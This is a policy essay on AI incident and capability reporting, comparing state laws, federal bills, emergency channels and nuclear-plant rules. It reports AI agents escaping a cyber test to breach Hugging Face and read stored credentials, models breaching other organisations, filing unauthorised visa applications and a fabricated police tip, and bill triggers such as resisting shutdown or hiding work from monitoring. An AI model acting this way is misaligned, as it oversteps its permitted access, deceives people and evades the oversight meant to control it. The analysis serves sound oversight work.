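California's emergency office is poorly suited to handle evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon or speed up an AI arms race. Its staff may lack the clearances to compare the report with intelligence, and they can't negotiate with foreign governments or direct the Pentagon. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to delay a release or order a company to secure its model weights better. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so if a developer's contract with a federal agency required secrecy about a model, California might receive no report on it.

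A state office can receive a report, recognise that it's serious and call someone in Washington, without handling the whole problem itself. It can also do some useful work itself. The California centre that hosts the portal already helps local governments join a network for sharing cyber threat information, so it could warn them about a new kind of attack. New York's financial regulator has almost a decade of experience in enforcing cybersecurity rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A state office may also be the only one with a legal right to the information, since the federal reporting duty ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

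This reply is convincing for incidents, because all three states let officials pass incident reports to the federal government. For internal-use summaries, it is convincing only in New York, where the office may send them to other government bodies. California's forwarding clause covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries, and Illinois's clause also omits them. A lawyer might find another basis for sharing an urgent summary with the federal government, but an official shouldn't have to look for one during an emergency.

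California and Illinois could fix this by adding the summaries to the list of documents that officials may forward. The change may not help for long, because a draft bill in Congress would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In the meantime, SB 53 doesn't stop developers from sending CAISI a copy of each summary on the day they file it with the state.

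## Reporting duties proposed in the US Congress

No federal law has replaced the reporting duty that ended with Executive Order 14110, but members of Congress proposed several replacements in 2026. Three House bills have published text, and all three would require developers to report to a cabinet department. They differ on what developers would have to report and what the department could do in response.

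On 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477 (LegiScan, 2026). On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after an incident. The same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which combines incident reports with outside audits and emergency orders.

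Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarised the draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The last row of the table is based on the assumption that each House bill becomes law on 1 January 2027.

| | Moran's bill | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dangerous capability, an attempt to evade control, or a theft of weights | An incident outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown | Theft of weights, loss of control, deception or catastrophic harm; an auditor's finding of imminent risk | A major safety incident; an outside evaluator's finding of imminent risk |
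| Deadline | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours for evaluators |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Power that follows | None over the model | An order to restrict, slow or shut down the system | An order to suspend or restrict development, internal use or release | A request to a federal judge to halt the model |
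| Start of the duty | After rules due by 30 June 2027 | After rules due by 1 April 2027 | Incident reports after 30 June 2027 at the latest; auditors' reports perhaps in 2028 | No public date |

### Seven days' notice of a capability

Only Moran's bill would require a developer to report a dangerous capability soon after finding it, even if nothing has gone wrong. It lists three kinds:

- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
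- capabilities that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise get;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer reasonably believes that this could seriously affect national security or public safety.

The seven days would begin when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that there is something to report, even if there has been no formal finding. Anthropic would probably have had to report Claude Mythos Preview well before the model's public announcement on 7 April. A developer could file with incomplete facts and add to them later. Each report would include the date of the discovery, so officials could check whether the company had met the deadline.

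The phrase "when unprompted" in the bill could let companies avoid much of the reporting it would require. People prompt a model for nearly everything it does, so a company could argue that a model which automates research on request has not done so "when unprompted". Congress could fix this by deleting the phrase.

The other problem is that the duty applies only to a "covered model", meaning one the Commerce Department has designated. If officials designate models by name, a company would not have to report a new model they haven't heard of, which is the kind they most need to know about. The department could avoid this by designating classes of models, such as any model that outperforms a company's last one on agreed tests.

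If both problems were fixed, the bill would improve greatly on state law. If the San Francisco developer found on 15 January that its internal model could automate most of its research, it would have to tell the Commerce Department by 22 January, nearly ten weeks before its first summary is due in California.

The Commerce Department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for failing to report, but the bill gives it no power to delay a release or require the company to secure its model better. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for violations of the reporting rules. Officials could still use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk", which would clearly allow them to warn power companies about a new kind of attack. If they used other legal powers to hold back the model because of the report, the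 company would argue that this was regulation, and a court would have to decide which clause prevailed.

### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about stopping systems that have already misbehaved. A company would have 15 days to report that a system had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden a capability or action from monitoring, escaped control, or done something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Homeland Security could then order any proportionate response, from suspending one user's account to shutting the system down. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

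When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, they cited OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had escaped an internal cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

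Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a second gap. The bill covers companies that offer the system in question to others, but the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The government could contest both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which does not seem to cover another company's live servers, and one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the whole episode was part of a structured test, so the breach probably falls outside the bill. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. They could fix the exclusion by limiting it to effects that stay inside the test environment.

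OpenAI has proposed that a company should give another organisation prompt written notice when the company's model, "during development or evaluation", gets past that organisation's security and reaches protected systems or data. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The notice would be useful to the affected organisation, but government officials would hear of the incident only if someone passed the notice on.

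The bill would also provide little early warning. The San Francisco developer would not have to report anything to Homeland Security in January, because its model had done nothing wrong. It might still not have to report in February, when the model began hiding its work, because nobody outside the company could use the model.

### The FRONTIER Act and its auditors

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident to CAISI. The July bill cuts the deadline to 72 hours after the company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief", and sends the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell law enforcement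 within 24 hours.

The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. A company would have to report a theft of model weights at once, whereas the state laws require a report only after the theft has led to death or injury. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from internal use on the same schedule as in New York, so an alarming discovery could still go unreported for three months.

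The bill's nearest equivalent to a capability notice would come from auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. If new capabilities invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, the auditor would have seven days to report this to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first. If the auditor thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

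An auditor who reached that conclusion on a Monday would have to refer it by Thursday. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the same day without a full technical assessment, and without a prior hearing if the danger was too urgent for one. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last up to 45 days. A final order could follow, lasting 90 days at a time.

But the power covers only "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending catastrophic risk, with "catastrophic risk" defined much as in the state laws. Many useful warnings would not meet this definition. If a model will let amateurs make a pathogen once its safeguards are stripped away, perhaps in six months, that is a reason to guard the weights today, but it isn't clear that the Secretary could order that.

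The order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did against Anthropic in June. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that the government, apparently caught by surprise, had scrambled to improvise a heavy-handed response, with no due process for the company. A defined power could make decisions fairer and also improve the information the government receives, since companies may report more freely if they know what officials can do with a report.

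Trahan has since started to revise the bill. According to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The self-improvement rules would fill a serious gap, because the July bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, does not mention the automation of AI research. Trahan released a summary on 19 November, but the bill text was still not out a week later, so it is not yet clear whether companies would have days or months to make the disclosure.

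### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Under Anthropic's draft, developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators registered with the department would report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet roughly the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for deaths and damage. Baker Botts's account of the list does not include automated research, though that is the danger Anthropic announced in November.

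The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one. Anthropic has an interest in this, since the government took two of its models offline in June without going to court. Requiring a judge's approval is still reasonable in principle, but a judge needs time to understand the evidence, and a model can do a lot of harm in the meantime.

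*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a better compromise. An emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Officials could act on the day they received a warning but would have to defend the decision within the week.

OpenAI's position is less specific. Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, with clear requirements for incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wrote that OpenAI was still working out which serious incidents the rules should cover, and he did not propose a deadline for telling the government about a new capability. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, even if the resulting law was imperfect.

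### Should Congress hear too?

Under both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, Congress would learn about a case only after the executive had issued an order. The FRONTIER Act sets a three-day deadline for telling Congress, while the Kill Switch Act sets none. If a department received a warning and did nothing, neither bill would require it to tell Congress at the time. The FRONTIER Act would also require an annual report on incidents, with company names removed, starting in 2028.

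Moran's bill would do more to keep Congress informed. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to notify ten congressional leaders of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. In less urgent cases, the bill gives the department 30 days to pass on developers' supplemental reports but sets no deadline for the original ones, possibly because of a drafting error. Under a literal reading, Congress might not learn that a model could automate AI research until the developer filed a supplemental report.

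The case for telling Congress is that one sceptical official could otherwise bury a warning. Most of these bills would send reports to the Commerce Department. In July, Bullock observed that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled doubt about AI safety concerns and had not publicly changed his mind after Mythos. Members of Congress could ask him what he had done about a report, fund more testers or change the law. They will have more reason to ask from January, when Democrats take over both chambers and President Trump remains in office.

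However, Congress can't order a company to do anything at short notice, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Members may also be tempted to use a warning they only half understand against the other party. Moran's list makes this worse because it includes the chairs of six committees but not the ranking minority members. When one party controls both chambers, that party would hold eight of the ten places.

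I would therefore keep the early notice but change who gets it. It would go to the four party leaders and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees, a total of four people from each party. They would need a page on what the model can do and what the executive has done so far, without technical details useful to a spy. The other committees could wait for the 30-day report, which should cover every original notice.

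Some members are already building an informal channel. According to Lau and colleagues, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs, plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess AI failures quickly. This could help in an emergency, but companies would not have to respond to the caucus.

### Written reports or resident evaluators

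All these reporting duties depend on someone deciding that there is something to report. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline in November, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. ARI has described in detail how such a system might work.

The proposal is modeled on the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. Government examiners would test each developer's models and inspect its safety practices. They would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing rules didn't address. ARI argues that testing and inspection catch different failures. Testing can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a threshold, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

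An examiner who attends the weekly testing meeting would notice if an awkward evaluation disappeared from the schedule, which is hard to detect from a written report.

Paying for examiners would be easier than finding them. Ten at each of six companies would cost $30 million a year, even at a generous $500,000 each, which is less than a third of what the June draft authorised for CAISI. But those 60 people would have to understand frontier models and not already work for the companies. They might also grow close to the staff they supervise, or hope to work for the companies, so an agency would have to rotate them and restrict where they could work afterwards.

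The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors instead. Bullock, discussing the Illinois law, warns that auditors paid by the companies they examine will compete to be the least demanding. The federal bill's licensing rules are meant to prevent this, and an auditor could lose its licence for missing a danger. But ARI thinks there is no healthy market for such auditors yet, and wants the government to do all the examinations at first.

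Resident examiners should supplement written reports, not replace them. An official who halts a model will need a record that a judge can review, and a deadline makes it possible to punish a company that hides something from its examiners. ARI's plan keeps both. Developers would disclose the state of research automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days. For the San Francisco developer, four business days from Friday 15 January would end on 22 January, because the Monday is a public holiday. The deadline in Moran's bill would fall on the same day.

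### Burden, state law and delay

The paperwork would be modest for the companies that matter most. Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the largest developers would generate at least ten routine filings a year:

- four summaries of risk from internal use;
- two auditor's assessments and two replies from the company;
- a compliance audit;
- a renewed registration.

The strictest duties begin at high levels of revenue and spending, which matters because a small company could not afford to meet them, while one with $5 billion in revenue can. Moran's bill lets the Commerce Department choose which companies to cover, but requires it to minimise "undue reporting burden". OpenAI also wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

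As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its effect on state law made it harmful on balance. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents if they replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

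Even if federal reporting duties matched the state duties they replaced, officials could be less informed for a while. The FRONTIER Act doesn't delay its limits on state law, but it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to open its reporting system. If the word "new" doesn't protect state laws already in force, a developer could stop reporting to California on 1 January 2027 and have nowhere to file a federal report until the end of June. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

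Trahan's November summary goes further and would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum standard, and told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a law that barred states from exceeding it. ARI would let a company satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules by complying with the federal ones.

Writing the rules would take months in every case. The auditing requirement would take longest to start, because the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for clients. If the department took its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then issued a licence at once, the deadline for hiring an auditor would fall in mid-2028. That delay is alarming if AI will automate most AI research in 2027 or 2028. Moran's seven-day notice would be much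 simpler to set up, and Congress could make it start sooner by writing an interim rule into the law, such as "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations", to apply until the department set its own thresholds.

Employees could report dangers in the meantime if the law protected them. The June draft protected only those who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock objects that legal work on frontier models could also create serious dangers. The FRONTIER Act's July text has no whistleblower section. A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), sponsored by Obernolte in the House, is meant to address this. It went to committee in May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that the committee had still not taken it up for amendment.

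### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the three main House bills has become law. Moran's bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day he introduced it, and in July LegiScan listed him as its only sponsor. The Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, has said that Congress could pass it before the current session ends.

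The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and at least one other. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Obernolte hasn't signed on to Trahan's changes and she may go ahead without him. Anthropic's draft was still an early, private document in November, and the House SAFE AI Act was still an outline.

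Senators have made their own proposals, including Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe recursive self-improvement, so it is closer to Moran's approach than to Lieu's. Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, which would set up a process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing and verifying models.

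Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They could pass a reporting bill in the House on their own, but would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto. A short bill like Moran's, which requires notice but gives officials no new power over models, may have the best chance of winning Republican votes.

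## Urgent reports and emergency channels

Most deadlines in the state laws and federal bills are days or weeks long. That is too slow if a thief is copying the weights of a model that can design pathogens, or if AI agents are still moving through another company's servers. In such cases, the developer has to reach an official who can act the same night. An emergency channel is an arrangement for doing this, agreed in advance. The US government began work on an incident-reporting system for AI companies in October 2026, after several companies had to improvise over the summer.

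### What the channel needs

New York will collect three contact names from each large developer, but developers also need to know whom in government to call in an emergency, at any hour. In August 2026, Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering such work, put the White House at the centre of the response. It also warned that power there is somewhat informal and can shift quickly. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that calls CAISI can't be sure whether it has also told the White House or should call there separately.

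Someone also has to staff the emergency channel at all hours. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Anthropic identified three breaches by its own models on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. That delay did little harm, as far as anyone knows, but a similar one could matter a great deal during an attack.

The line has to be secure and should not run through the developer's network. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets stored in the company's internal systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer in that position can't assume its email is private. A separate phone and a way to verify the caller would solve most of this problem cheaply.

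Companies and governments need to agree on levels of severity in advance, which is difficult. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. Companies and officials can also see the same event very differently. When an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to a live government website, the company said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. According to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), the White House called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems.

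The first notice should be short, because a company that waits until it understands everything will report too late. It needs to cover which model is involved, what has happened or could happen, whether the danger is continuing, who else knows, and whom to call back. Fuller notices can follow. Hugging Face's public statements in July, described in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, followed this pattern. On 16 July the company reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. On 27 July it added a detailed timeline and findings about customers' content. It later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack and, on 30 July, about which outside organisations' systems had played a part. An official who insisted on a final account would have waited at least two weeks.

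### How nuclear plants report

American nuclear plants have used this kind of channel for decades. The main regulation is 10 CFR 50.72. The time limits below come from it and from related Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, as of 2025.

| Time limit | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes after the signs of an emergency appear | Recognise the emergency and declare its class |
| 15 minutes after declaring it | Warn state and local governments |
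| 1 hour after declaring it | Notify the NRC |
| 4 hours | Report less urgent events, such as a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require, or any safety matter on which it plans a news release |
| 8 hours | Report conditions such as a seriously degraded safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | Send a written report on the event and its causes |

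Emergencies at nuclear plants fall into four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", and each plant lists the instrument readings and events that trigger each class. Staff call the NRC's operations centre, which has people on duty day and night. They don't have to explain the cause in the first call, but they must call again if conditions get worse and keep the line open for as long as the NRC asks.

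The eight-hour rule is the most useful precedent for AI capabilities. It applies to a plant in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety", meaning a state its safety studies did not cover, even if nobody has been hurt and no radiation has escaped. A developer is in much the same position if its new model is far better at breaking into computers than the model's safeguards were designed for.

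The comparison is imperfect. A reactor's operators watch it continuously, so the four-hour and eight-hour deadlines can run from the event itself, but AI developers often learn weeks later, from records, what a model did. Engineers also know fairly well which readings mean a reactor is in trouble, while researchers disagree about what a model's test score means. And the NRC can take away a plant's licence, a power that no American agency has over an AI developer.

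A simplified version for AI could have three levels. A developer would call within an hour if weights were being stolen or a model was still active in someone else's systems. It would call within a day if the danger had stopped but the victim didn't know, or if a model with an alarming new ability was already in wide internal use or close to release. For other capability findings, 72 hours would be enough, since a well-guarded model doesn't quickly become more dangerous.

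### What companies did in 2026

The table gives four dates for each of six incidents. In each incident, an AI system accessed real websites or computers in ways its developer had not intended.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; date of OpenAI's own notice unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
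| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's breach | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Anthropic's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | 8 October | By 10 October |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 10 October |

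The police tip is the only case with a full set of dates. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a Claude model being tested invented a claim about an unsolved murder and submitted it to a website that collects tips. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the submission and another nine to tell the police. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the nine days to three, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery.

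The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July followed a similar course. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, so at least 85 days passed before the company identified them. It then took three days to notify the testing partner and the three organisations, though it had still not reached one of the organisations by 30 July. Anthropic wrote that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring rule, because otherwise a company could meet the deadline while checking its records only occasionally.

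The Australian government learned of OpenAI's access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. If OpenAI discovered the access on 9 September, it was slow to detect it but gave notice within a day, whereas if it knew on 19 June, it waited 83 days to report it. Telling these failures apart requires the date of discovery, so every notice should include it, as Moran's bill would require.

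The visa applications took at least 38 days to come to the government's attention, and the one from May took at least 130. PJ Media dates the larger batch to August 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, dates all 20 applications to between May and August 2026. Anthropic told officials on Thursday 8 October, and the White House task force responded with a public warning to the industry by the next day.

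### The company that called the police

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. It published its first account on 16 July and said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August (OpenAI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed its involvement to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack.

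An emergency channel might have shortened this if the government had used it to call the companies. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and only a handful of developers had agents likely to be capable of one. An official with a list of after-hours phone numbers could have asked all of them on 16 July whether they were running cyber tests that weekend. OpenAI's agents were still active on 19 July, when, according to Axios, they found a weakness in a machine beneath their testing environment. With three days' warning, the company could have stopped them earlier.

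It isn't clear when OpenAI itself told the government. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public post, that the White House was monitoring the incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, urged Congress to ask which internal rules governed when OpenAI would tell leadership, victims, police and government, and whether staff had followed them. It noted that what policymakers learned still depended on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's post of 30 July gives the dates when the company told the victims and mentions that it notified the public registry that had hosted a malicious software package, but doesn't mention telling any government.

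Both companies followed up fairly well. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in its first notice, added an update on 29 July, and published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the notice. A nuclear plant would have had 60 days to write its report. Anthropic extended its search and found a fourth incident. In September, it reported that a later scan, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, had found no others as severe. OpenAI's report also includes a plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response, which should at least make it clearer who inside the company must respond.

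### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names the vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

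The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, wrote that this started its 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. They would end on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and the control of models and accountability for them.

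Incident reporting is among the task force's main jobs. According to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Michael is to build the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks, "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues. A finding that a new model has dangerous capabilities would have to come under "other issues". Michael could easily fix this by adding dangerous capabilities to the list before the system is built.

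The task force has already talked as if companies had a duty to report. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force told companies that notifying the government and repairing any harm was "not optional", and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Its statement didn't specify a penalty, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how anyone would check compliance. Stan reports that the October meeting didn't cover new laws or rules. A company that ignored the warning would risk the president's anger. That may well be enough to make companies comply for now, but a future administration might care less about whether they report.

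Clayton said on 17 October that a timely and comprehensive reporting process was a central priority, and cited the visa case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. She is promoting her own bill, but she is right, because an executive task force can set up a phone line in weeks but only a law would oblige companies to use it after the task force has gone.

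Reports sent through the channel might also go straight to a prosecutor. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force, which will organise criminal and civil enforcement and also act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A developer that reports a break-in by its agent may be reporting a crime, so its lawyers will want to review every sentence, and the first notice will arrive days late. Hersman's proposed firewall between reports and law enforcement would reduce that delay.

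Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would, among other things, set guidelines for reporting incidents (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Common forms and severity levels from such a body would be useful, but it couldn't provide a government official to receive urgent reports.

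### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on AI. Axios reported the agreement on 25 September, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations included dialogue with China among his priorities for the Super Intelligence Force.

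The channel's most obvious use is to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese hospital network. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt call could calm them. But American officials can only pass on what they know, so the international channel can be no faster than the domestic one. If the company took nine days to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face began, American officials might in good faith deny any involvement for the first week and then have to retract the denial.

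Capability warnings are harder to share through such a channel than incident reports. If an incident affects China, Beijing may find out anyway, so Washington gives away little by admitting it. But telling China that an American laboratory has a model that can defeat hardened networks would reveal a military advantage and perhaps speed up a rival's work. Governments might still share defensive advice, such as a warning to repair a certain kind of system, without explaining how they learnt of the weakness, but they are unlikely to share more than that soon.

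### A route for employees

An employee may know of a danger that the company hasn't reported, so employees need to be able to use the channel without going through management. Nuclear plants must post notices telling workers how to contact the Nuclear Regulatory Commission directly, and the regulations forbid employers to punish anyone who does.

California's SB 53 gives some AI workers similar protection. It covers those who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and safety staff who report that their employer has broken the law's transparency rules. A tester who saw the company miss the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would therefore be protected if they told the Attorney General. The tester would have less protection for revealing that the company had kept quiet about a dangerous capability, because the law doesn't require companies to report one promptly.

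SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. The company must update the employee who made a report each month and inform its officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. That schedule is reasonable for a complaint about poor record-keeping but far too slow for an emergency. The law also lets employees write to "a federal authority" but doesn't specify one, so an engineer has to guess which agency would read the message.

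The stalled federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting workers who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if the company broke no law. Congress could add a single office and phone number, with staff cleared to take calls about secret work. Some callers will be mistaken or have a grudge, so the office should check each claim with a second source before raising an alarm. It shouldn't start by asking the employer, at least if the question could identify the caller.

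### Warnings that have no victim

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its review two days later. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed that a model had been inside their systems, and they might not have known for months if Hugging Face had not raised the alarm.

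When a developer finds that a model could do something dangerous, there is no outside victim to notice and report it, as Hugging Face did when it saw strange traffic and called the police. Companies in the incidents knew that a victim might speak first, so the incidents probably make voluntary reporting look better than it would be for capabilities.

The best evidence against this pessimistic view is OpenAI's warning about Astra. The company published its doubt about the model's cyber capabilities after one day, as quickly as it had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic took six days to disclose the breaches it found in July. But OpenAI's warning came only 17 days after its Hugging Face disclosure, when it had strong reasons to look careful. One quick warning at such a moment is weak evidence of what a company would do at a quieter time, or with a finding it hoped to exploit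 commercially.

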